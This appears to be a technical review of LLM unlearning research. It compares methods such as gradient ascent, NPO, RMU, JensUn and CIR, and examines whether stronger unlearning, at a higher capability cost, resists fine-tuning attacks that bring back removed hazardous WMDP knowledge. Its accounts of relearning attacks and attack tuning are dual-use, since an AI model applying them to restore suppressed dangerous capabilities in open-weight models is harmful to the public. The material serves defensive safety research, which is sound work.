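# Does a larger capability cost make unlearning harder to reverse by fine-tuning?

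## What unlearning does, what it costs and how relearning is measured

Machine unlearning is further training that aims to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. In a large language model, that knowledge may be a person's private data, the text of a copyrighted book, or facts that would help someone make a biological weapon. Retraining the model from scratch without the texts that contain it is usually far too expensive for a model with billions of parameters, so unlearning uses a comparatively short run of fine-tuning instead.

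Fine-tuning can reverse unlearning. Anyone who holds the weights can train the model a little further, and much of the knowledge often returns. This is called relearning, and it can happen without an attacker, when a user adapts the model to a harmless task. A developer hoping to slow relearning might unlearn more aggressively and accept a model that is worse at other things. Whether this works depends on how researchers measure the strength of unlearning, the loss of other capabilities and the speed of relearning, and they measure each in several ways.

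### The objective and its settings

Most methods need two collections of text. The forget set holds the knowledge that should go, and the retain set stands for everything on which behaviour should stay as it was. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, for example, built a forget set for biosecurity from research papers and used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. Training then minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

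$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and α sets how much the retain loss counts. Unlearning strength is how strongly the forget loss affects the weights. A smaller α makes unlearning stronger, and a higher learning rate or more steps usually will too.

Papers express the weighting of the forget and retain losses differently, which makes their coefficients hard to compare. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) weights the retain loss by α and the forget loss by 1 − α. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) uses two separate coefficients, 2 for forgetting and 16 for retaining on one dataset, and 0.25 and 1 on another. The balance depends on the ratio of retaining to forgetting, which is 8 on the first dataset and 4 on the second. The losses also differ in scale between methods, so a coefficient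 measures strength only within one method. In *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026), for example, the weight λ ranges from 0.01 for gradient ascent to 11.0 for SatImp.

Four forget losses are common in unlearning papers. In their formulas, π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the current model assigns to answer y after prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the original model assigns to it, and E_f and E_r are averages over the forget set and the retain set.

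- **Gradient ascent** lowers the probability of every forget-set answer, without limit:

$$L_{GA} = E_f[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)]$$

- **Gradient difference** does the same while continuing ordinary training on the retain set:

$$L_{GD} = E_f[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)] - \alpha \, E_r[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)]$$

- **Negative preference optimization (NPO)** lowers the same probabilities relative to the original model, and eases off on each answer as its probability falls:

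$$L_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta} \, E_f\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

- **Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)** pushes the model's internal activations h on forget-set text towards a fixed random direction u, scaled by a constant c, and holds the activations on retain-set text near their original values h₀:

$$L_{RMU} = E_f\|h - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha \, E_r\|h - h_0\|^2$$

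Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed on a simple classifier that the gradient of the ascent loss stays roughly the same size even after the model has stopped predicting the forget-set answer. The weights therefore keep moving, and their distance from the starting point can grow linearly with the number of steps. In their experiments, general performance quickly dropped to zero and the output turned to gibberish, which they called catastrophic collapse.

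NPO multiplies each example's ascent gradient by a weight, which follows from differentiating the loss:

$$w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}, \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}$$

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the model becomes less likely to produce the answer. When an answer's probability has dropped to a tenth of its original value, its weight is 0.18 with β = 1 but still 0.89 with β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent, so lowering β is itself a way to make unlearning stronger.

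RMU's forget loss reaches its minimum when the model's forget-set activations equal c·u, where c is the magnitude to which RMU scales those activations (*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, 2024). Further steps mostly keep them there, and moving them further requires a larger c. RMU also usually trains few weights. In *Layered Unlearning*, it steers the activations of layer 7 and trains only layers 5 to 7. Doubling the number of steps therefore changes the model much more under gradient ascent than under RMU.

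### Capability cost, damage and compute

Most of the numbers in this field come from two multiple-choice tests. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) covers hazardous knowledge, and a model's score on it should fall after unlearning. The current version has 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) covers general knowledge, and the score on it should stay the same. The pair remains standard, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports WMDP for forgetting and MMLU for utility.

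Capability cost is the drop in abilities that the model should have kept, measured after unlearning and before anyone attacks the model. A larger capability cost does not necessarily mean more forgetting, even before any relearning. Li and colleagues started with Zephyr-7B, which scored 65.5% on WMDP's biology questions and 58.5% on MMLU. LLMU, an older unlearning method, lowered the biology score by 6 points, with a capability cost of 13 points on MMLU. Their own method, CUT, which steers activations much as RMU does, lowered the biology score by 36 points, with a capability cost of 1.5 points.

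An MMLU average can also miss part of the capability loss. CUT mostly preserved scores in college biology but greatly reduced them in virology and computer security, which are closely related to the hazardous material. MMLU also does not test fluency. LLMU's score on MT-Bench, which rates conversational ability, fell from 7.33 to 1.00, a far worse result than you would expect from its MMLU score.

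Damage, as distinct from capability cost, is disturbance of the weights during unlearning. Later training may repair it, so a badly disturbed network can end up with a small capability cost. The repair may also bring back the unwanted knowledge. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) fine-tuned an unlearned model on general instruction data to restore its weakened question answering. MMLU accuracy recovered, but so did the model's memory of the news articles it had unlearned, although the instruction data was unlikely to contain them. The lower MMLU score had been a real capability cost when measured, but it was not evidence that the articles had been removed from the weights.

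Compute cost is the machine time that unlearning takes. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) calls RMU "computationally expensive" because it needs gradients over both datasets, which is unrelated to how much MMLU accuracy RMU loses. Papers use the word "cost" for all three quantities, but a method can take a lot of compute and remove few other abilities, or the reverse.

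### The retraining-on-T test

The simplest relearning test is to train the unlearned model on the forget set again and measure how fast accuracy recovers. But this training may teach the model the facts from scratch, so a rise in accuracy is weak evidence that the weights still held them.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) introduces a test that avoids this, called retraining on T (RTT). The test uses facts that are independent of one another, such as the years of unrelated twentieth-century events, split at random into two parts, T and V. The developer unlearns both parts, then the attacker fine-tunes the model on T and tests it on V. Knowing the year of one event does not reveal the year of another, so if the model scores above chance on V, it must be using knowledge that survived in the weights.

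In their experiments, each dataset had five parts of 157 questions, four for T and one for V. They unlearned from plain text but attacked and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that a method could not pass by suppressing one format. They tried six learning rates, checked accuracy after each of six epochs (passes through the data), and kept the best result, averaged over two choices of V. They estimate that, with samples of this size, the result is uncertain by up to about 5.5 points either way.

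Keeping the best attack is essential, because a defence has to hold against whichever attack works. In symbols, the quantity that the developer wants to make small is

$$\max_{\text{attack}} \; E\left[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U_{T \cup V}(\theta))\big)\right]$$

where U is the unlearning method and the average runs over random splits. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, show how far a weak attack can mislead. Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, whereas outside testers have found that the best defences hold for only around several hundred steps. Examples and steps are different units, since one step processes a batch of examples, but some of the disagreement comes from attacks that the original developers did not try.

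High accuracy on V shows that the knowledge was still there, but low accuracy may mean either that the knowledge was removed or that the method hid each fact separately, so that uncovering the facts in T did not uncover those in V. The test also needs independent facts, so it is unsuitable for a skill such as programming.

### Reference points and measures of recovery

A post-attack score needs a baseline. Random guessing on four-choice questions gives an average of 25%, but the practical floor is somewhat higher. When Deeb and Roger ran their attack on a model that had never seen their invented birthdays, the best score was 31.2%. At least some of the excess over 25% probably comes from picking the highest of many noisy results.

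The original model's accuracy, before and after the same attack, is the upper reference point. Deeb and Roger define the recovery rate as the unlearned model's post-attack accuracy divided by the original's. This rate includes correct guesses, so if the original scores 60%, a model that knows nothing and scores 25% by guessing still has a recovery rate of 42%.

The standard for real removal is the oracle model, which developers train from scratch without the unwanted data. Zhang and colleagues define the goal of unlearning as behaving like this model. Deeb and Roger instead set a condition on the weights. For example, after a model unlearns the year the World Health Organization was founded, its weights should not be predictably different from what they would have been if the year were 1949 rather than 1948. A model could give the same answers as the oracle and still fail this condition,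 so a full comparison has to include the fine-tuning attack. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) surveyed work up to mid-2026 in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* and found no method that achieves equivalence to the oracle.

Researchers measure recovery mainly by post-attack accuracy, by the recovery gap (post-attack accuracy minus accuracy just after unlearning), or by the number of fine-tuning steps the model needs to reach a given threshold. These measures can rank the same models differently. The figures below are invented examples for an original model that scores 60%.

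| Model | After unlearning | Post-attack accuracy | Recovery gap | Steps to reach 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26% | 50% | 24 points | 60 |
| B | 40% | 50% | 10 points | 15 |
| C | 26% | 42% | 16 points | not reached |

Model B ranks as the most robust by that measure because it has the smallest gap, but the gap is small only because unlearning removed less from B to begin with. An attacker recovers exactly as much from B as from A, and does so sooner. Model C ranks second, even though an attacker recovers the least from it.

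The same effect appears in published results. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, added their technique, MCU, to a combination of two earlier ones and tested it on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. The gap between accuracy before and after the attack fell from 17.0 points to 5.7. Post-attack accuracy fell from 37.2% to 31.6%, a real gain, but accuracy before the attack rose from 20.2% to 25.9%, which accounts for half of the reduction in the gap. The original 20.2% was also below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that scores below chance has not lost more knowledge than one that guesses, though its gap will be larger.

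Counting steps to a threshold comes closest to the everyday sense of "slower recovery". Deeb and Roger object that the count has no reliable baseline, so it can't show on its own whether the method removed the knowledge or hid it. An oracle would provide one, but few researchers can afford to train it. The count also depends on the attacker's learning rate, and a model can score well just by becoming slow to learn anything, including harmless tasks (a loss of plasticity). For comparing models, accuracy after the strongest attack is the safest single figure, provided that every model faces the same attack budget. Measuring accuracy at several points during the attack also shows how quickly each model recovers.

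### Two hypotheses and what they predict

Casper and colleagues write that defences that do withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to come with "major tradeoffs to a model's general knowledge and fluency". If this is true in general, there is a robustness–utility frontier, a set of models whose robustness can't be raised without a larger capability cost.

The opposing view is that capability loss and robustness to relearning are largely independent, and that robustness depends on which parts of the network unlearning changes rather than on how strongly it changes them. Xiao and colleagues argue along these lines. They say that common methods mostly alter a few dominant directions in the model's activations, and that relearning restores those same directions first.

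| Experiment | If a frontier governs | If cost and robustness are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen one method | Post-attack accuracy falls as capability cost rises | Capability cost rises while post-attack accuracy stays high |
| Compare different methods | The more robust methods have the higher capability costs | Capability cost says little about which method is robust |
| Match methods on capability cost | The best methods end up close together | Large differences in robustness remain |

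Neither view is tenable in its most extreme form. Replacing all the weights with random numbers would remove the hazardous knowledge along with everything else, so a total loss of ability does make unlearning robust. And any collection of models has a frontier, because some models are not beaten by any other on both ability and robustness. The disagreement is about models that people would still want to use. For those models, the useful questions are how much post-attack accuracy changes for each point of MMLU lost, and whether a better method gives the same protection with no loss.

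The experiments also support different kinds of conclusions. If applying one method more strongly doesn't make its unlearning harder to reverse, that counts against pushing that method harder, but other methods might still trade capability for robustness. If robust methods tend to lose more capability, something else they share may explain the correlation.

### Calibration to equal retained performance

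Matching methods on cost is harder than it sounds. Deeb and Roger did it by adjusting each method's settings and keeping, for their main results, runs that lost at most 5% of the original accuracy on the retain set. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, found that models react so abruptly to such settings that even intensive tuning often misses the desired level. They proposed to calibrate after unlearning instead, by averaging the old and new weights:

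$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + \alpha\,\theta$$

This α is a mixing factor, unrelated to the weight on the retain loss. The mixture is the original model at α = 0 and the fully unlearned model at α = 1. Wang and colleagues use a binary search to find the largest α at which the mixture keeps a set share of the original's performance on retained data, 95% for the small model Phi-1.5 and 90% for Llama-2-7B. They then compare how much each method has removed, measured by extraction strength, which is high when the model can complete a memorised answer word for word from only a small part of it.

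Before calibration, gradient ascent had reduced extraction strength to nearly zero on both the forget set and the retain set, so it appeared to erase thoroughly but left the model useless. In one test, Llama-2-7B had to forget 5% of TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. The original model's extraction strength on those facts was 0.77. After calibration, it was 0.70 for gradient ascent and 0.11 for NPO, so nearly all of the apparent forgetting under gradient ascent had depended on ruining the model. But when the task was to forget 1% of the facts, gradient ascent did better than NPO, with an extraction strength of 0.13 against 0.25.

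The matching is approximate: in the 5% test, retained scores still ranged from 0.71 to 0.78. Wang and colleagues also used relearning attacks to choose their metric, but not to rank the calibrated models. To test robustness, a researcher would have to calibrate the models first and then attack them, though mixing moves the weights back towards the original and may itself make recovery easier. Calibrating to 90 or 95% also allows a fair comparison of methods only when the capability loss is small. To learn whether a larger loss makes unlearning harder to reverse, the researcher would have to repeat the comparison at lower targets, say 80% and 60%, and see whether post-attack accuracy falls too.

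## Experiments that make one method stronger

Researchers can test whether stronger unlearning is harder to reverse by applying one method at several strengths and running the same fine-tuning attack on each resulting model. They can vary the strength by changing the number of training steps, the learning rate, the number of deletion requests the model goes through, or the amount of disruption the developer accepts before stopping. They can then plot each model's accuracy after the attack against its capability loss.

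In Deeb and Roger's 2024 experiments, the retraining-on-T attack recovered 88% of the original accuracy on the held-out facts in models held to a 5% loss on the retain set. A model that first scored 60% would return to about 53%, which is about 79% of its original lead over guessing. Unlearning with a small capability loss therefore gave little protection at the time, but the result doesn't show whether accepting a larger loss would have given more.

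### More training steps

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, doubled the training steps of four methods and attacked all eight models. One of the four is their own method, JensUn. It trains the model to answer forget-set questions with a fixed phrase, "No idea", and to keep its original output probabilities on the retain set. Both losses use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions P and Q are:

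$$\text{JSD}(P \| Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P \| M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(Q \| M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

Here D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a more common measure of the same thing. The Jensen–Shannon divergence has an upper limit, so the forget loss can't run away as it does under gradient ascent. It also starts gently. If q is the probability that the model gives to the next word of "No idea", the total size of the gradient on the model's output scores is:

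$$\text{KL: } 2(1-q) \qquad\qquad \text{JSD: } q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$$

At q = 0.01, these come to 1.98 and 0.046, so the KL version pushes about 43 times as hard at the start, when the model still matches the original and the retain loss has no gradient to oppose the push. Singh and colleagues attribute an early drop in answer quality under KL to this imbalance, and the model did not recover from that drop.

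They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a forget set of 100 questions about five lesser-known historical subjects, such as the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. To test forgetting strictly, they asked each question in 15 paraphrases, with and without other questions and answers in front, and counted a fact as remembered if the model got any version right. The original model scored 76%.

Each attack lasted 600 steps with 16 examples per step. The "benign" attack used 200 general-knowledge questions, and the "adversarial" attack used the 400 retain-set training questions, which cover neighbouring topics such as other eruptions. Neither set contains the forgotten facts. To measure capability cost, a judge model compares the unlearned model's answers to general prompts with the original model's. A win rate of 0.5 means the two models' answers are equally good.

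| Method | Steps | Win rate | Forget accuracy before attack | After benign attack | After adversarial attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 200 | 0.22 | 2% | 51% | 53% |
| Gradient difference | 400 | 0.15 | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| RMU | 200 | 0.37 | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| RMU | 400 | 0.36 | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| KL to "No idea" | 200 | 0.36 | 1% | 40% | 51% |
| KL to "No idea" | 400 | 0.38 | 2% | 43% | 51% |
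| JensUn | 200 | 0.48 | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn | 400 | 0.53 | 1% | 3% | 3% |

With JensUn, doubling the unlearning steps cut accuracy after the adversarial attack from 23% to 3%, and the win rate did not fall. This is the clearest published case of more unlearning adding robustness without a measured loss of capability. Doubling the steps barely improved robustness for the other three methods. Gradient difference was the only method whose win rate clearly fell, and its accuracy after the attack stayed at 53%.

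Forget accuracy before the attack did not predict forget accuracy after it. At 200 steps, gradient difference, KL and JensUn all scored between 0% and 2% before the benign attack, and 51%, 40% and 3%, respectively, after it. The 400-step JensUn model looked slightly worse than the 200-step one until the attack.

The evidence that robustness improved is stronger than the evidence that capability did not fall. With 300 prompts, the win rate has a standard error of up to 0.03, so the rise from 0.48 to 0.53 could be noise. The win rate is also the only measure of capability in the comparison of step counts. At 200 steps, JensUn had already lowered MMLU from 59.6% to 57.7% and accuracy on held-out retain questions from 60.1% to 56.0%. Both could have dropped further by 400 steps without changing the win rate. The 20-point gain in robustness is too large to come from the choice of 100 questions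 alone, but differences between training runs may account for part of it, because the comparison has only two step counts and a single figure for each.

There is also no figure for how well the attacked models learned the attacker's own questions, so a loss of plasticity could explain the result. A more direct attack offers some reassurance. Singh and colleagues trained a JensUn model on the forget-set questions for two of the five topics and tested it on the other three. It answered 3 of 60 questions after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. This supports JensUn as a method, but they did not repeat the test at different unlearning strengths.

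*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers a far longer range of steps. The researchers trained a small transformer, with 12.6 million parameters, on sentences from an invented grammar. The grammar builds each 16-token sentence through four levels, and at each level a symbol expands into two lower ones by any of six interchangeable rules. After a million steps of pretraining, they fine-tuned the model for up to ten million more on sentences that used only three of the six rules for each symbol. The loss has no term that specifically penalizes the three omitted rules, so this is narrow fine-tuning and not an unlearning method, but it isolates the effect of training for longer.

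The model soon stopped using the deleted rules in its own sentences. Internally, it went on treating a deleted rule as a synonym of the kept ones, and it could still interpret deleted rules when they appeared in a prompt. These abilities decayed only after orders of magnitude more steps. Luo and colleagues explain the two timescales by the way the weights move. Their optimiser, Adam, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step. If the steps all point the same way, the weight moves a distance of ηt after t steps. If the direction fluctuates at random, it moves only about η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a distance d is therefore:

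$$t_{\text{steady}} \approx \frac{d}{\eta} \qquad\qquad t_{\text{random}} \approx \left(\frac{d}{\eta}\right)^2$$

Tripling the learning rate should thus suppress the output three times as fast and destroy the internal representations nine times as fast. Their measurements at three learning rates fit this prediction. They also changed the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of words that were already very unlikely. The representations still decayed on the same schedule, which suggests that continued pressure on the unwanted output did not erase them.

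They then took checkpoints from throughout the fine-tuning, retrained each on the full grammar, and counted the steps until the model used deleted rules 45% of the time, close to the normal 50%. At all four levels, longer fine-tuning made this relearning slower. The slowdown began while the representations were still intact, because fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable and the attacker had to reverse that first. They also trained a network from random weights, which provides the kind of baseline that Deeb and Roger found lacking. From checkpoints before the representations decayed, the model relearned the rules of the upper three levels much faster than the new network learned them. From the last checkpoint, it was still faster than the new network at the top level but slower at the other three.

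Relearning became slower while performance on the kept rules improved throughout. In this toy language, the fine-tuning data cover everything the model is supposed to keep. A general-purpose model's retain set covers only a small sample of its abilities, and a long random drift of the weights could destroy many of the others. The treatment was also extremely long, at up to ten times the length of pretraining, and the relearning times come from a single random seed.

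Luo and colleagues found the same order of events in a small model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. Well before step 100, the model had stopped writing French but could still relearn it immediately. It lost that ability only later. An unlearning run of a few hundred steps, or somewhat longer, may therefore end while the knowledge is suppressed but still intact.

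### More permitted disruption

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that unlearning is fragile because it disrupts too much. Different facts produce mostly the same activity inside a model. In a small Llama model, they found that an update to unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" disrupts "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. Unlearning can make "Paris" less likely by, for example, weakening the model's representation of the word "capital". Ordinary text also uses such shared features, so almost any later fine-tuning will repair them and restore the forgotten fact.

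Their method, CIR, tries to leave the shared features alone. In a neural network, the update to a layer's weights is the product of two vectors, the activation coming into the layer and the gradient arriving at its output. CIR filters both before multiplying them:

1. It runs the forget set through the model and records the two vectors at each MLP module, the part of a transformer layer where much of the factual knowledge seems to sit.
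2. It finds the average vector and the principal components, which are the directions in which the vectors vary most from text to text. Sondej and Yang assume that directions common to many texts are not specific to any one fact.
3. It subtracts the part of each vector that lies along those directions, using 24 components for activations and 36 for gradients.
4. It multiplies the filtered vectors to get the weight update, and recomputes the components after each pass through the data.

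For an activation a, with m the average direction and p₁ to p_k the components (all of length 1), the third step is:

$$a' = a - (a \cdot m)\,m, \qquad a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (a' \cdot p_i)\,p_i$$

The forget loss itself works on the MLP outputs. It pushes them until they no longer point in their original direction on forget-set text.

Sondej and Yang tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, using WMDP questions that the model could answer better than chance. They stopped each run as soon as the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, which is a very small limit. If the loss starts at 2, a 0.1% rise lowers the typical probability the model gives the correct next token by about 0.2%, while a 3% rise would lower it by about 6%. The attack followed the RTT design, with 100 epochs of training on four fifths of the facts and a test on the rest.

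The comparison methods were gradient difference and Circuit Breakers, which pushes the model's overall activations on forget-set text away from their original direction. Neither lowered accuracy by more than one point under the 0.1% limit, so Sondej and Yang raised the limit to 3% for both. They report that CIR still reduced post-attack accuracy 80 times as much in biology and 30 times as much in cybersecurity, mainly because the other methods barely lowered it. CIR was weaker when run without any training on a retain set, and post-attack accuracy in that setting was 51% in biology and 41% in cybersecurity.

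Two of their experiments vary the amount of disruption. In the first, they ran CIR 50 times on cybersecurity questions and let each run continue past the 0.1% mark. For each run, they recorded the lowest accuracy the model reached before the mark, then attacked the finished model. The attack never restored accuracy above that level, so it could undo only the forgetting that happened after the mark.

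The design weakens this striking pattern as evidence. Sondej and Yang found the 0.1% mark by trial and error, as the highest value at which the rule held for these runs, so the same runs can't also test the rule. The runs also differed in their losses, learning rates and number of filtered components, and some had no retain training. The more disruptive forgetting always came later in a run, and may have been fragile because the easily separated knowledge had already gone.

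The second experiment is closer to a true dose test. They reran CIR on the cybersecurity questions with a limit of 1%, ten times the earlier budget, and accuracy after the attack was only slightly lower than before. They conclude that disruptive unlearning is not robust. However, accuracy may already have been near the level of guessing, where no method could lower it further. They reply that the model's probability of generating the harmful answers kept falling, so unlearning was continuing. This answers the objection for accuracy before the attack. To rule out a floor on accuracy after the attack, they would also have to show that the generation probabilities recovered.

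The floor may also be well above 25%. They note that some of the cybersecurity questions are easy to guess, for instance because the correct option is the longest. Their breakdown of the results covers only 28 questions, so a gain of a few points would be hard to detect. Other runs in the paper give weak evidence of such a gain. Without retain training, post-attack accuracy was 41% at the 0.1% limit, and 37.4% for the best setting in a search at 0.5%. The second figure is the lowest from its search, so some of the difference is probably luck.

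The filter has a much larger effect when the limit is fixed. In the same search, with the same layers and the same 0.5% limit, post-attack accuracy was 57.2% with the Circuit Breakers loss alone and 43.7% with CIR's filter added. In these experiments, the choice of what to disrupt mattered more than the limit the developer set.

Sondej and Yang also suggest that their threshold explains the near-zero robustness that Deeb and Roger found. The two papers' thresholds are in different units, one a 5% fall in accuracy and the other a 0.1% rise in loss. Their methods also differ, so comparing the papers can't isolate the effect of disruption.

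### Higher learning rates and more requests

Raising the learning rate usually reduces capability more than adding steps does. When Singh and colleagues raised it for RMU from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, MMLU fell from 56.6% to 44.8%, while forget accuracy fell only from 19% to 14%. They did not test whether fine-tuning could reverse the unlearning in those models.

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) did attack their unlearned models, which covered a wide range of damage, including total collapse. Most of their experiments use Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, and a forget set of scientific abstracts and computer code. They gave the model either one deletion request or several in sequence, then briefly retrained it on as much data as it had unlearned. They called the forgetting reversible if accuracy on the forget set returned close to its original value.

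After a single unlearning request, fine-tuning always reversed the unlearning. For gradient ascent, doubling the learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁻⁶ lowered retained accuracy from 54.0% to 49.5%, compared with 65.5% for the original model. One pass of fine-tuning over the forget set then restored forget accuracy to around 77% with most of the six methods, close to the original 78.9%.

After 100 requests, gradient ascent had done far more harm:

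| Learning rate | Retained accuracy after unlearning | Forget accuracy after unlearning | Forget accuracy after relearning | Retained accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.5% | 78.9% | – | – |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 14.4% | 16.8% | 80.8% | 65.2% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.2% | 9.1% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.8% |

The two weaker settings ruined the model and did not prevent relearning. In a further run at a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶, forget accuracy fell to zero, and relearning brought it back to over 78%. Forgetting became irreversible somewhere between that rate and 3 × 10⁻⁵. At the higher rate the model could do nothing useful, and it scored about 20% on CommonsenseQA both before and after relearning, which is chance level on a test with five options per question. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. All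 three recovered fully from near-zero accuracy at 6 × 10⁻⁶ but hardly at all at 5 × 10⁻⁵.

This attack uses the forget set itself, so Xu and colleagues also tested relearning on other data. The 6 × 10⁻⁶ model started with a forget accuracy of zero. Relearning on retain-set text raised that accuracy to 75.9%, and relearning on the same amount of unrelated text raised it to 65.7%. Unrelated text can't have taught the model those abstracts and code, so most of the knowledge had survived the complete collapse of the model's output.

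The collapsed models perform similarly but differ internally. Xu and colleagues measured how far the average activation in each layer had moved along the two directions in which the original activations vary most. After 100 requests, this distance was about 10 at the lowest rate in the table, 12 at the middle rate and 133 at the highest. Retained accuracy had nearly gone at all three rates, so the capability cost was severe in every case, but only the highest rate caused damage that a short relearning run could not repair.

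The number of unlearning requests also affects the strength of unlearning. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, relearning mostly restored the model after six requests, raising its score on the forget set from 36.3% to 70.5%, but could not do so after a hundred. Xu and colleagues saw an even sharper difference when they used gradient ascent at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ to unlearn mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 80.1% to zero with either six or a hundred requests. Relearning brought it back to 77.8% in the six-request model, but it stayed at zero in the hundred-request model. More requests also mean more material to forget, so these comparisons don't vary strength alone.

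Gradient ascent without a retain loss is the crudest method available, and it is fair to ask whether better methods behave in the same way. Xu and colleagues ran four of them on the same task at the same three learning rates. Apart from RMU, these were UnDIAL, which trains the model towards its own outputs with the unwanted answers marked down; AltPO, which rewards alternative answers while penalising the original ones; and PDU, which treats forgetting and retention as a constrained optimisation problem. Subtracting their figures at neighbouring doses gives the points of retained accuracy lost before the attack, and the points by which post-attack forget accuracy fell in return:

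| Method | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶: retained accuracy lost | Post-attack accuracy lowered by | 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵: retained accuracy lost | Post-attack accuracy lowered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 20.1 | 1.3 | 33.4 | 33.0 |
| UnDIAL | 10.2 | 0.4 | 30.8 | 17.8 |
| AltPO | 13.1 | 1.7 | 31.5 | 23.5 |
| PDU | 17.3 | 2.7 | 31.0 | 30.9 |

The first increase in dose was a very poor trade-off, losing between 6 and 26 points of retained accuracy for each point of protection gained. The second was much better, losing close to one point for each point gained with RMU and PDU. But it left retained accuracy between 4.8% and 18.4%, and no developer would release a model with accuracy that low.

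RMU differs from gradient ascent in one way that favours the idea of a frontier. After relearning at the highest rate, its retained accuracy returned to 56.8%, about 9 points below the original, while its forget accuracy reached only 45.5%, about 33 points below the original. The harm was therefore partly selective, since it slowed the return of the unwanted knowledge while most of the other knowledge came back.

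Xu and colleagues also found a few models in which forgetting seemed to last without a collapse. These models combined gradient difference with WAGLE, which updates only the weights with the most influence on the forget set. After 50 requests at 2 × 10⁻⁵, retained accuracy was 9.6 points below the original, and relearning on retain-set text raised forget accuracy only from 37.8% to 46.9%. At 4 × 10⁻⁵, retained accuracy was 14.1 points below the original, and relearning on unrelated text raised forget accuracy from 27.8% to 31.5%.

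This looks like a trade-off between robustness and utility in the range where a model is still usable. But the stronger model was tested against a weaker attack, so the two results don't show that losing an extra 4.5 points of capability added any robustness. Neither model was tested against relearning on the forget set, and Xu and colleagues say that as little as 10% of that set restored performance in their main experiments.

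### The shape of the dose curve

Most of these curves are flat until the model is close to collapse. Within the range of capability loss that a developer might accept, pushing gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL or RMU harder changed post-attack accuracy by a few points at most. The CIR results suggest that post-attack accuracy drops early, with almost no capability loss, and then stays flat. JensUn's curve falls without a measurable rise in capability loss, so its robustness gain didn't come from giving up capability. None of the experiments shows the steady trade of capability for robustness in a usable model that we would expect if a single method followed a frontier.

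The tested doses are too widely spaced to rule out a sudden drop in post-attack accuracy. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, UnDIAL's retained accuracy falls from 49.2% to 18.4% between the second and third learning rates, with no measurements in between. Post-attack accuracy could fall gradually across that gap or drop suddenly near the end. A better experiment would test at least five doses that lower MMLU by 1 to 10 points, and repeat each with several random seeds. JensUn and CIR currently have two doses each in the usable range.

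A finer sweep would still leave the cause uncertain, because a higher dose moves the weights further, makes the unwanted answers less probable and harms other abilities, and any of these could slow relearning. The grammar study partly separates them, since relearning slowed while performance on the kept rules improved. Experiments on full-size language models still need a control that loses as much MMLU accuracy as a heavily unlearned model, but for an unrelated reason such as random noise in its weights, and then gets a standard dose of unlearning. If the lost capability protects against relearning, this control would resist it as well as the heavily unlearned model does.

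The attack also has to be tuned separately for each dose, because a model whose weights have moved further may need a different learning rate to recover. An attack tuned on a low-dose model can make a high-dose model look safer than it is. Singh and colleagues searched for the best attack length but used one learning rate for every model, and Xu and colleagues fixed the amount of relearning data. Both choices favour the higher doses. The flat curves are more convincing because they stayed flat despite this bias, but JensUn's fall from 23% to 3% needs to be confirmed with an attack tuned separately for each model.

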